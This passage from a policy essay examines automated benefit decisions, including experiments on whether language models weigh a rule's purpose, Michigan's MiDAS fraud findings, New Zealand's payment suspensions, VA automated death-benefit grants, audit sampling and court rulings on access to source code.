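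The first study used four such rules, with 115 people and 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. Some of the scenarios had already appeared online, so the models might have memorised people's answers. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new matching scenarios and kept them offline until after the models' training data ended.

Both text and purpose affected the answers of people and every model. In the new scenarios, the two had almost equal effects on the models' answers. The regression coefficients, which measure the strength of each effect, ranged from 2.6 to 3.5 for text and from 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new scenarios than in the old ones, which nobody had predicted. All four models did the same, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for their answers. However, GPT-4o failed the attention check in about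 a quarter of its answers, which the researchers discarded.

The five experiments together covered 13 models, including some more recent ones. The models remained sensitive to both text and purpose when the researchers changed the instructions and the rating scale. Raising the models' reasoning effort usually made no detectable difference, although it led Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-oss to give purpose somewhat more weight.

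Nunes and colleagues looked for answers that depended on both a rule's text and its purpose, carried over to new cases and stayed stable under irrelevant changes in wording. They did not require a model to match people in every respect. Their standard differs from Posner and Saran's, and an agency cannot use either one to determine whether a model's answer would be lawful. The scenarios also stated the rule's purpose in a sentence and supplied all the relevant facts. In a real case, the purpose may be in dispute and the crucial fact may be missing from the file.

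Other research on how models read rules is less favourable. Harvard Law School reports that a researcher named Chen sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to see whether they could pass as an "ordinary reader" of legal texts. Okediji, a member of the American Bar Association's task force on AI, says the results show that the models do not currently interpret texts as people do.

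The experiments are easier to reconcile if recognising a rule's purpose and acting on it are separate abilities. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, whereas Katz and Zamir asked for a decision and told the model which considerations to use. A model may well be able to recognise that applying a rule would defeat its purpose and still apply it because it has been instructed to follow the law.

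### Using a model to find misfires

Agencies have begun to try language models in appeals, but published accuracy figures are hard to find. In 2024 Gizmodo reported that Nevada planned to have a Google model read the transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend decisions to human referees. Officials expected this to cut the time for writing some decisions from several hours to five minutes. A referee who spends five minutes on a decision is unlikely to check the recommendation against the transcript. The VA's figure of close to 94% of issues decided correctly covers its whole claims process, with and without the automated summaries.

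The experiments suggest a more modest use. When the rule engine proposes to stop the disability benefit over an unreturned form, a model could read the file and answer separately whether the regulation requires the payment to stop and whether stopping it would serve the aim of ending payments to people who are no longer entitled. If the file contains a hospital letter, the answers should differ, and the model would flag the case for an official. Because the model doesn't make the decision, an unnecessary flag takes some staff time and a missed one leaves the claimant no worse off than without the model, provided the agency doesn't treat the absence of a flag as approval.

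An agency can try this on closed files before using it on live ones. It would select the files of several hundred stopped payments, including some that officials or tribunals later restored, remove everything written after the stop, and count how many of the restored payments the model flags. It should also count the flags on payments that were rightly stopped, since a model that flags everything saves no work. The model's misses will probably be similar to one another. In the first study by Nunes and colleagues, people's answers to the same scenario varied more than the models' did, although the difference was statistically clear only for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. A model that misses one kind of hardship may therefore miss it in nearly every file, whereas someone in an office of twenty people would probably notice it.

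### When review makes a difference

By April 2026, the VA's tool was handling about 50,000 claims a month. Spending fifteen more minutes on each to read the original records would take 12,500 hours a month, or the work of about 90 full-time staff. An agency of this size could afford that, but at the July hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and punished employees who missed production targets.

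The official also needs the authority to depart from the software's proposal, and doing so has to be no harder than agreeing. Australia's penalty system gave officials no way to spare a person the penalty once they accepted that she had no excuse. The VA's software allows overrides, but staff have to justify their decision only when they disagree with it, which gives a tired official a reason to agree. An agency could ask officials for a sentence of explanation whenever they approve a decision against the claimant.

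The reviewer needs the whole file, with the summary as a guide to it. If the file lacks the crucial fact, as it did for the woman in hospital, the reviewer must be free to phone and ask for it.

The reasons an official records for an override should show what kind of problem he found. Most overrides would fall into three categories: the software misapplied the rule, a fact was wrong or missing, or the rule gave an unreasonable result. A programmer can fix the first kind, better data may prevent the second, and the third should go to the people who write the rules. The official should write the reason himself. Posner warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, and an official who signs a model's draft may not have had those reasons either.

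Somebody then has to read the reasons and change the system. The inspectors reported in April 2025 that VBA's start-date calculator produced wrong dates and that all 12 overrides of it in their sample were correct. Until VBA repairs the calculator, a wrong start date will be corrected only if the person handling the claim notices it.

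## Telling people the reasons and correcting wrong decisions

People can often spot mistakes in decisions about them that the agency can't, because they know what they earned and where they were in a given month. To check a decision, they need a letter that states the facts it was based on. If someone appeals and wins, the agency still has to find everyone else it wronged in the same way.

### What a usable letter contains

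The woman who missed the invented heating grant by €8.33 might get a letter with one sentence of reasons, "Your income is too high." She has earned €950 a month since May, so she may suspect a mistake, or she may assume that the computer knows better. A usable letter would give her the rule, the facts and their source, the calculation, and a way to object:

> We have refused your claim for a heating grant. You can get the grant if you live alone and your average monthly income in the six months before your claim was €1,000 or less. We count the six full calendar months before the month of your claim, which are April to September. Your employer reported paying you €1,300 in April and €950 in each of the other five months. That makes €6,050, or €1,008.33 a month. If a figure is wrong, or you think we should have counted a different six months, you can phone or write to us by 30 November.

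If her employer reported the wrong wage, she can send a payslip. The sentence about calendar months may help her more, because it reveals a choice about how to interpret the rule, which she could challenge.

A rule engine already holds all these figures, so the letter costs almost nothing extra to produce. But the engine can supply only the facts it has. The letter could give the woman in hospital the exact dates when the engine issued her form and when the 30 days ran out, without mentioning that a hospital stay might excuse her. The agency has to add that itself, by listing the circumstances in which an official could decide differently.

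### What the law requires

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a notice detailing its reasons, and a hearing, before it stops their payments. Otherwise someone entitled to the money might have nothing to live on while she disputes the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, but the agency had already told the recipient its reasons and let him reply in writing, which is more than the 30-day rule provides.

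American courts have since applied these principles to software. In *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues describe a tool that Idaho adopted in 2011 to set budgets for disabled people's home care. An assessor scored how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, then typed the scores into software that calculated the budget. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho began to receive calls from people who had no idea why the state had cut their support. The state did not give them a copy of the assessment form or show them all the results.

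Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for more than 4,000 people, and they won on constitutional grounds. The judge found that the state had built the tool on a small, unrepresentative dataset, had not updated it each year as it knew it should, and had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. Copying so many scores by hand also made human error very likely. A fuller letter would have helped people challenge their budgets but could not have made those budgets reasonable.

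Sometimes an agency cannot explain its decision. Calo and Citron report that Arkansas used an automated system that reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and that state officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. A duty to give reasons therefore also limits which systems an agency can lawfully use.

Recent lawsuits over Medicaid concern the same duty. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal court ruled that Tennessee's Medicaid programme had violated enrollees' right to due process. Families in Florida sued over notices that gave reasons such as excess income but not the figures behind them.

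In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

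This right does not depend on whether a system learns from data, so it can cover ordinary rule engines, which the AI Act leaves out. For the heating grant, an agency following the court's suggestion would tell the woman that she would have qualified if her April wage had been €50 lower. That is accurate and easy to follow, but it leaves out the choice of calendar months, which she would most want to dispute. An agency should therefore also explain how it read the rule.

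American tax law has moved towards detailed notices. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thinks someone owes more tax, it normally has to let her go to the Tax Court before she pays. It can skip this step for "math errors", which include wrong sums and omissions such as a missing identification number. The taxpayer then has 60 days to ask the IRS to reverse the charge, or she loses her right to go to court before paying. A 2025 law, the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act, requires these notices to describe the error in plain language, identify the line of the return, show the calculation and give the deadline. The deadline matters most because a taxpayer who doesn't understand the letter may well put it aside for two months.

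### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency did almost the opposite. The state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state's auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which began making fraud findings in October 2013.

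In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised how the system worked, according to people who sued over it:

1. MiDAS compared claims from the previous six years with employers' records. It spread a person's wages for each quarter evenly over the weeks, even if she had truthfully reported weeks without income.
2. If the figures differed, it sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire through her online account. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The questionnaire did not explain what had aroused suspicion.
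3. If she chose certain answers, or did not reply within ten days, the system found that she had committed fraud.
4. The agency stopped any current benefits and demanded the old ones back, with a penalty of four times the amount.
5. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take money from her wages and tax refunds.

Someone the system accused of claiming $2,000 too much would therefore owe $10,000 plus interest. Many of those accused had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts, and the agency did not verify their postal addresses before sending the demands. MiDAS went further than the 30-day rule by treating silence as proof of deliberate deceit, so it would have classed the woman in hospital as a fraudster before she got home.

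People who found out in time still struggled to object. According to the plaintiffs, the state auditor found that the agency left well over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. The agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers, so debt collection staff told callers who needed another department to hang up and dial again. According to the court's later opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the manager of the collection unit testified that she had no power to stop a collection.

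The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later the federal labour department told her that the agency had to investigate fully and let the accused person rebut the allegation before making any fraud finding. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

The agency then reviewed old cases. Associated Press (2017) reported early results in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings, the source of the often-quoted 93% error rate. The complete review, finished in August 2017, covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. According to the State of Michigan, the computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of those decisions. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts total reversals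 at about 44,000 and refunds at $20.8 million.

Those totals imply that the agency also reversed roughly 44% of the cases the computer passed to an investigator. Human involvement seems to have helped, although investigators may have received different kinds of cases. But they were still wrong almost half the time, probably in part because they used the same figures as the computer. In one batch of these cases, averaged quarterly wages contributed to 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual wages in the same way.

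The state has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In the *Cahoo* case, the District Court held that the forms had not given people adequate notice that they were being accused of fraud. But the agency's supervisors won on appeal because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Compensation came from a separate class action against the agency, *Bauserman*, which began in 2015 and took almost nine years.

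### Why appeals leave most errors in place

Suppose a defect in a rule engine produces wrong decisions for 1,000 people, and 5% of them appeal and win. The tribunal has decided every appeal correctly, but 950 people still have the wrong decision. In general, the share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is the proportion of affected people who appeal multiplied by the proportion of those who win.

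In Michigan, people had appealed in 4,955 cases and had not in 62,784, an appeal rate of about 7%. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud confirmed in only 8% of appeals, which implies that about 92% succeeded.

| | Share who appeal | Share who win | People put right, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
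| The example | 5% | 100% | 50 |
| A better letter doubles the appeals | 10% | 100% | 100 |
| Michigan's rates | 7% | 92% | About 67 |
| One successful appeal leads to a search | Any | One win is enough | Up to 1,000 |

The Michigan row is approximate because the auditor may have counted different appeals and some of the people who did not appeal had committed fraud, but the totals support the same conclusion. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only 4,955 wrong findings, at most about one in ten, leaving about 44,000 for the agency's own review. In the Robodebt scheme, by one estimate, tribunals corrected a far smaller share.

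Better letters would raise the appeal rate and are worth having for people whose cases involve a one-off mistake, but they can't do much about a defect that repeats. Appeals, like complaints, come mostly from people with the time, confidence or help to make them.

An agency can still use successful appeals to decide where to look for other mistakes. In Michigan, about 92% of appeals succeeded, and the agency later reversed 85% of the computer's findings that nobody had appealed. The auditor reported the success rate in February 2016, 18 months before the agency finished its review. In other cases, a high success rate may be a poor guide to the decisions nobody appealed, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case.

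After losing an appeal, an agency can check whether the same error affected people who didn't appeal by having an official review a hundred similar cases, drawn at random from those in which nobody appealed. If the error affects at least 5% of those cases, the sample has more than a 99% chance of including one. The official who handles the lost appeal should record whether the cause could recur, as a missing exception or a wrong date in the code could, because the agency only needs to check other cases when it could.

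Searching for past mistakes takes staff time and reopens decisions that people thought were settled. It may also reveal that the same defect overpaid some people, as a few of Colorado's wrong rules did. If the agency bills those people, claimants will have a good reason to oppose such searches. The agency should therefore decide beforehand not to recover the overpayments, at least where the person could not have known.

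### New Zealand's missing numbers

In March 2026 New Zealand introduced a real version of the yearly review form. Under a 2025 law, about 330,000 people who receive certain benefits must confirm their circumstances each year, and the Ministry of Social Development suspends their assistance if they don't reply in time. The ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes two things that went wrong in the first few months.

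One error was in the law. Pensioners get a Winter Energy Payment towards their heating. Nobody intended to suspend it over an unreturned form, but the ministry had failed to have an exclusion written into the legislation, so the software applied the law as written and suspended the payment for 16,270 people.

The other was a backlog. The ministry had expected about a third of those who replied to report a change, but about 80% did. Far fewer people used the online form than it had planned for, so staff had a lot of paper to process. Some people returned everything on time but lost their payments because nobody had read their replies. Because of an error in the email system, some people also did not know they had a letter waiting online.

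The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’* describes Tom Evison, who is 84 and lost his Winter Energy Payment and his disability allowance through separate errors. On 25 July, after he had already been to his local office, he received a letter warning that his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances by 28 July.

A staff member first asked about the winter payments on 30 April, two days after they began. Staff and clients asked more questions over the next three months. Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that they were told the system was operating as intended under the legislation, which was technically correct. The ministry treated each query as one person's problem, and its senior leaders heard about the issue only on 13 August. The first query might have been enough to reveal the problem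 if an official had asked whether anyone had meant pensioners to lose their heating money.

In August the ministry also could not say how many people had lost payments because of the backlog, or for how long, since the information was in individual client files, so ministers had no reliable answers. According to the Otago Daily Times, the prime minister told parliament he was confident that nobody had wrongly lost a main benefit. The social development minister first gave the same assurance, but then answered "Possibly" when an opposition member asked whether delays had led to benefits being cut.

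Staff read 51,000 files one by one. They found 2,460 people who had lost a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390, and 11,990 who had lost supplementary help such as a housing allowance, with average arrears of NZ$140. Some people were in both groups. If each file took ten minutes, the search took about 8,500 hours.

Better records would have made most of this unnecessary. If the system had stored the date each reply arrived, the date someone processed it and the reason for any suspension, an analyst could have listed everyone whose reply arrived on time but whose payment stopped anyway. Staff would have had to log each paper form when it arrived, before anyone had time to read it. The software could also have used the arrival dates to prevent the harm by delaying every suspension where a reply was waiting to be processed.

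A list from a database can still be incomplete. Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* reported that the ministry first counted 14,862 pensioners without their winter payment, then found two groups it had missed, which added 1,408 people. A search also covers only the benefits someone chooses to include. In September the newspaper's *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended* reported that there might be further cases and that the ministry would not say how many. An agency should publish how it drew up its list, so that people who think they belong on it can come forward.

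### Putting people right

An agency should first stop the process, because it affects more people each day it runs. The agency should stop collecting old debts as well as making new decisions. Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in 2015, but in early 2017 it was still settling the lawsuit that made it suspend collections. An agency can pause collection for a whole group before it has worked out who owes what, because it can resume if the debt turns out to be real.

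Once the agency has a list, it can reopen the decisions without waiting for applications. New Zealand did this for the winter payments. Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update* told pensioners that the ministry would contact them and they did not need to do anything. Michigan's review also covered people who had never appealed. If people had to apply for a correction, many of those who missed the original form or did not appeal would probably be missed again, including anyone who is ill.

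Repaying the money is usually easier than compensating people for what followed, because the agency knows what it withheld or took. Australia cancelled the averaged Robodebt debts without assessing each one. But a refund doesn't cover the interest on a loan or recover a lost home. Carr describes people in Michigan whose homes went into foreclosure, who filed for bankruptcy and who still failed credit checks years later.

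Michigan assessed compensation claims individually. In October 2022 the attorney general announced a settlement for people who had wrongly lost wages, tax refunds and other assets, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). They had to return claim forms by 14 April 2023, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared $20 million, an average of roughly $6,700 before any legal fees. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* quotes a lawyer as saying that everyone would get more than they had lost, with substantial extra sums for those who had suffered a traumatic event.

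These are good terms, but MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The state's Supreme Court had limited who could recover, as MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) notes, so we can't tell from the gap how many people missed the deadline or never heard about the settlement. But most of those accused got nothing from the state beyond any refund they were due.

The alternative is a flat rate, where everyone on the list gets the same sum. The Dutch government promised €30,000 to each parent it had wronged over childcare benefit. Under a flat rate, people get their money sooner and don't have to document a painful period of their lives, but some get more than they lost and others much less.

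Whether a flat payment costs more than individual assessment depends on how much the losses vary and how long they take to assess. Suppose an agency's mistake cost 500 people €200 each in fees and interest, and another 500 people €800 each. If assessing a claim takes €300 of staff time, individual assessment costs €800,000, of which only €500,000 reaches the victims. Paying everyone €800 would cost the same, cover every loss and avoid the wait. If an assessment cost only €100, assessing each claim would be €200,000 cheaper than the flat payment.

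Assessment is also slow on a large scale. At two hours a file, Michigan's 44,000 reversed cases would take 50 people about a year. A sensible compromise is to repay the money automatically, add a modest flat sum, and let anyone with larger losses claim the difference. People who accept the flat sum should keep the right to claim more, because those in the most trouble are the least able to turn down quick money.

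An agency needs legal authority to compensate people for wrong decisions. In New Zealand, everyone whose payments the ministry wrongly suspended received arrears, but none will get compensation because the law does not authorise it. An agency can't give itself that power after something has gone wrong, so a legislature that permits automatic suspensions should provide for compensation in the same act.

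## Auditing the system

New Zealand and Michigan learned about their mistakes late, from staff queries and lost appeals. An audit looks for mistakes without waiting for either. It can ask three separate questions about an automated decision:

1. Does the code follow its specification?
2. Does the specification match the law?
3. Do the results serve the rule's purpose?

A system can meet its specification, comply with the law or serve the law's purpose without doing all three. Australia's penalty software followed its business rules after those rules had stopped matching the statute. The engine in the hospital example follows both its specification and the regulation but defeats the regulation's purpose.

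The three questions also require different evidence. A programmer can check the code against the specification from her desk. Checking the specification against the law takes someone who can read both. To judge whether the results serve the purpose, an auditor needs facts about people's lives that the system may never have recorded. Agencies mostly do the first check, which takes the least work. The Swedish auditors found that agencies had done little to check whether their fully automated decisions were correct.

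### A system that could only grant

The VA, the US veterans' agency, also pays a monthly benefit to the spouses, children and parents of veterans who died because of their service. Software grants some of these claims with no human involvement. It scans the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules to the data it extracts, and writes the decision and the letter. It cannot refuse a claim, and any claim it can't grant goes to staff.

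The VA Office of Inspector General's (VA OIG's) *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 of these automated grants, made between September 2023 and August 2024. It found that the evidence supported most of them, but that at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural deficiency, and at least 2% had legal errors that led to improper payments totalling at least $2.7 million. Unlike VA OIG's override review, this one drew its sample from all the grants in its scope, so it could find errors that nobody had noticed.

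Most of the deficiencies were in the reasons and letters. Federal law requires the VA to summarise the evidence it considered and to tell the claimant which facts it found in her favour. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 letters left out the favourable findings and typically referred the survivor to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. Favourable findings bind the officials who handle the claim later, unless the findings were clearly mistaken, but a widow who doesn't know that the VA has accepted her marriage as valid can't hold it to that finding.

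Other deficiencies were minor. About 6,500 internal summary sheets listed their contents in the wrong order. Nearly all the decisions lacked a long explanation that the VA's manual required, but staff often left it out too. The VA dropped the requirement after the inspectors raised it. The figure of 8,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the software did. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate. The office in charge closed the report that month without changing anything, because it thought the decision and the letter together listed enough.

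One wrong payment in the review came from confusing two diseases with similar names. *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* (Lostritto, 2026) describes a veteran with hypertension, or high blood pressure, which the VA had accepted as connected to military service. The veteran died in 2023 of respiratory failure and lung disease, with pulmonary hypertension as a contributing condition. Pulmonary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and the VA had not connected it to the veteran's service. The software treated the two conditions as the same and granted the claim. *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the claim was granted in two days and the payments came to $22,692. The inspectors said linking the two conditions would have required a medical opinion.

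The code may have worked exactly as its designers intended. If the specification was to look for the veteran's condition among the causes of death, the word "hypertension" was a match. But under the law, a service-connected condition must have caused or contributed to the death, and a matching word doesn't establish that.

### The checklist and the agency's objections

VBA, the VA's benefits arm, had separate quality checklists for automated decisions and staff decisions. The checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the software had misread data, departed from its own rules or granted a claim because of a defect. It did not cover whether the decision letter contained everything the law requires or whether the list of evidence was complete.

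VBA defended the difference by arguing that the staff checklist exists to catch variation between people, which software doesn't have. The argument has some merit, since reviewers don't need to read 8,000 letters to find that the template lacks a paragraph, but they do need to compare the template with the statute, and to do so again whenever either changes. VBA agreed to revise the checklist, and VA OIG closed that recommendation in July 2026. VA OIG's recommendation to make the decisions and letters themselves comply with the law was still open in late August.

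VBA also maintained that its automated death decisions complied with all legal requirements. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and lets the VA put them in either the decision or the letter. But the findings appeared in neither, so this argument does not show that the decisions complied. VBA's pension staff had agreed in May 2025 that the VA was not giving survivors proper notice of the findings.

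Nieberg and Lostritto both report that the inspectors thought the software might also be refusing valid claims. That conflicts with the review's own description, in which every claim the software can't grant goes to staff. But survivors can still lose money when the software grants a claim, for example if it sets the wrong start date or leaves out the extra payment for a carer. In an earlier review of automated burial and plot allowances, VA OIG estimated that about 2,000 claims, or 16%, were underpaid by a total of $1.9 million, or about $950 each. A family that has just received an allowance has little reason to suspect that it is too small, so appeals probably reveal few of these errors.

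### How many cases to check

If a defect affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of decisions with the defect | Chance that 20 cases include one | Chance that 160 cases include one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 33% | 96% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% | About 3,000 |

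The inspectors sampled 160 automated grants, and all of them broke the rules on listing evidence. The same formula accounts for their figure of "at least 8,000" rule-breaking decisions. If 1.9% of all the decisions had followed the rules, a sample of 160 would have had only about a 5% chance of including none of them. The inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that at least 98.1% of the decisions, or 7,969, broke the rules.

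They later checked 20 more decisions, from September and October 2025, and found similar errors. That sample is large enough to confirm a fault that appears in nearly every letter, but too small to show reliably whether VBA had fixed the payment errors. If 5% of grants still had payment errors, a sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

The payment figures are less certain because the inspectors found only nine payment errors in their sample. Half the sample came from about 1,000 deaths involving hypertension, which had looked riskier in early tests, and the other half from about 7,500 other deaths. To estimate a total, the inspectors counted each sampled hypertension case as roughly 12 decisions and each of the others as roughly 90. This gave 418 decisions with payment errors, worth $6.7 million, but the true number could plausibly be between 124 and 713. The inspectors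 therefore published cautious lower limits of about 190 decisions and $2.7 million. The "at least 2 percent" figure is based on the lower limit, and the best estimate is about 5 percent.

VBA objected that the review did not explain how the inspectors had determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. VA OIG replied that it had never concluded this and had split the sample only to test its suspicion. The published figures support this reply. The estimate of 418 works out only if five of the nine errors were among the 80 hypertension cases and four among the other 80, and a difference of one case is no evidence that hypertension claims are more prone to error. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the main findings, although the inspectors could have avoided it by publishing the split.

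Random samples are a bad way to find rare defects. A defect in one case per 1,000 would affect about eight of these grants a year, and the inspectors would have needed to read about 3,000 files to have a good chance of finding one. But after finding the pulmonary hypertension case, an auditor could search the records of all 8,100 grants for others where the death certificate lists a different disease with a similar name to the veteran's service-connected condition.

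Invented cases can reveal a defect no matter how rarely it affects real claims. A tester could submit a claim for a veteran who had service-connected diabetes mellitus but whose death certificate lists diabetes insipidus, an unrelated disease. If the software grants the claim, the tester has found the defect with a single case. The agency still needs random samples to catch common defects that nobody thought to test for.

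### Comparing software with staff

VBA staff handle reductions in disability payments, for example when a veteran's condition has improved or an earlier decision was clearly mistaken. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made at least one error in about 34% of the 27,100 cases they closed in 2024, with a plausible range of 27% to 42%.

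Compared with deficiencies in nearly all the automated grants, 34% makes the staff look much better. But if we count only errors that led to improper payments, the order reverses, with about 15% of the staff's cases affected and about 5% of the automated grants. Neither comparison is fair, for several reasons:

- The software keeps only the claims that meet all its conditions, which are presumably the easier ones. Before staff can reduce a payment, they have to write to the veteran, wait at least 60 days and consider any reply.
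- The two reviews counted different errors. In the August review, a reduction counted as an improper payment if the warning letter gave the wrong reason, even if the VA was right to reduce the payment. In the April review, a faulty letter did not make a payment improper.
- The 34% is a central estimate, whereas most of the headline figures for the software are lower limits.

To compare the software with staff fairly, VBA could randomly select a tenth of the claims the software would grant and have staff decide them instead. Reviewers would then check both groups using the same list, without knowing which decisions came from the software.

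The August review is more useful for showing the kinds of mistakes people make. Staff wrote warning letters from local offices' own templates, and some letters gave the wrong reason or did not mention the right to a hearing. In other cases, staff proposed a reduction and closed the file without deciding. One veteran with lung cancer was overpaid about $43,000 as a result. The inspectors recommended standard letters and an automated report of unfinished cases. But standard letters were the problem with the death benefits, so VBA will need a lawyer to check the new ones before it makes them compulsory.

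Scattered errors are also harder to correct. By 22 June 2026, VBA had fixed 184 of the 191 errors that the inspectors had identified, but the inspectors estimated that about 9,300 cases contained errors, most of them in files they never opened. With the death benefits, by contrast, VBA can correct the template once and send a better letter to everyone who received the old one.

### Access from outside

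The inspectors, who could read the files and interview the staff, knew more than Congress did. A 2022 law required the VA to send Congress a plan for modernising its computer systems and to describe how it would follow certain principles, one of which was that automation "should not be end-to-end". Neither the plan nor its supplement disclosed that software was granting some death benefits with no human involvement. The VA's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational because the law used the word "should". They may be right, but the law still required the VA to describe its approach, and without that disclosure Congress could hardly question the practice.

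In Spain, the dispute was over the code of BOSCO, a government program that has decided since 2017 which poor households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity company enters a household's details and sees a green or red flag, which it must follow. If the flag is red, neither the company nor the household learns which condition the household failed.

Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's technical documents and source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council gave it the specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. They accepted that the code was the state's intellectual property and that publishing it would help hackers reach tax and disability records. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls intellectual property an excuse for hiding how such programs decide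 on people's rights.

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court reversed those decisions and ordered the government to hand over the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*). The court reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, which matters much less when the state writes a program to carry out its own public duties. The government could also limit misuse by attaching conditions, such as a ban on passing the code on.

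The court accepted that disclosing a program's code makes its security weaknesses more dangerous. But this is true of all software, so if it justified a refusal, nobody could ever obtain a public agency's code. Disclosure can also improve security, because outsiders may find weaknesses that the agency missed. Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

The court also held that a description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check precisely whether the program's instructions match the legal conditions. It gave weight to Spain's lack of an independent authority to do this checking.

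I would put the court's point in terms of the three audit questions.

Civio could already use the specification to compare the designers' reading of the rules with the law. With the code, it can also check whether the program follows that reading. Neither shows how many poor households BOSCO wrongly refuses because a database is out of date, or how many never apply, so finding that out would take data on the results.

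Swedish courts settled a similar dispute sooner. The municipality of Trelleborg used software to decide applications for social assistance and refused a journalist's request to see the source code. In 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled that the code was an official document covered by Sweden's right of public access.

Arkansas used a formula to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many had their hours cut. It took lawsuits to reveal that the software supplier's version of the formula left out diabetes problems and coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours. In both cases the code did not follow the intended formula. The amputee who lost care because he had no "foot problems" is a different case, because even a perfect copy of the formula could have produced that result. A lawsuit can force officials to answer questions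 under oath, but it requires a client who has already been harmed and a lawyer willing to take the case.

### Are programs easier to examine than people?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. People often don't know why they decided as they did, or won't admit it, but an examiner can change one fact about an applicant, run the program again and see whether the result changes. Their argument is mainly about learned models, and it depends on rules that require organisations to keep the necessary records and let others examine them.

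The argument should apply even better to rule engines, whose conditions people wrote down. An auditor can put a thousand invented claims through an engine overnight, and being tested won't change its decisions. Officials can decide invented cases too, but they get tired, disagree with one another and may notice that the cases are fake.

In practice, agencies often lack the necessary records or don't understand their own systems, as in the Dutch and Arkansas cases. Better access to the code would not have solved the problem at the VA, which left its incomplete evidence lists uncorrected for years after an analyst reported them.

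Kleinberg and his colleagues are therefore right about what software makes possible, provided the agency keeps each version of the code and the data behind each decision. The agency could also offer a test copy, separate from the real databases, on which outsiders can try invented cases. A test copy of BOSCO would have let Civio find many errors without the security risk that worried the lower courts, though an exact check would still have required the code.

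Software has much less of an advantage when auditors ask whether a scheme serves its purpose. The VA inspectors began with a list of claims the software had granted, so they could not count the survivors who were entitled to the benefit but never received it. To find those survivors, an auditor would have to start with a sample of veterans who had died and find out what happened to their families.

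## Settling who answers for an automated decision

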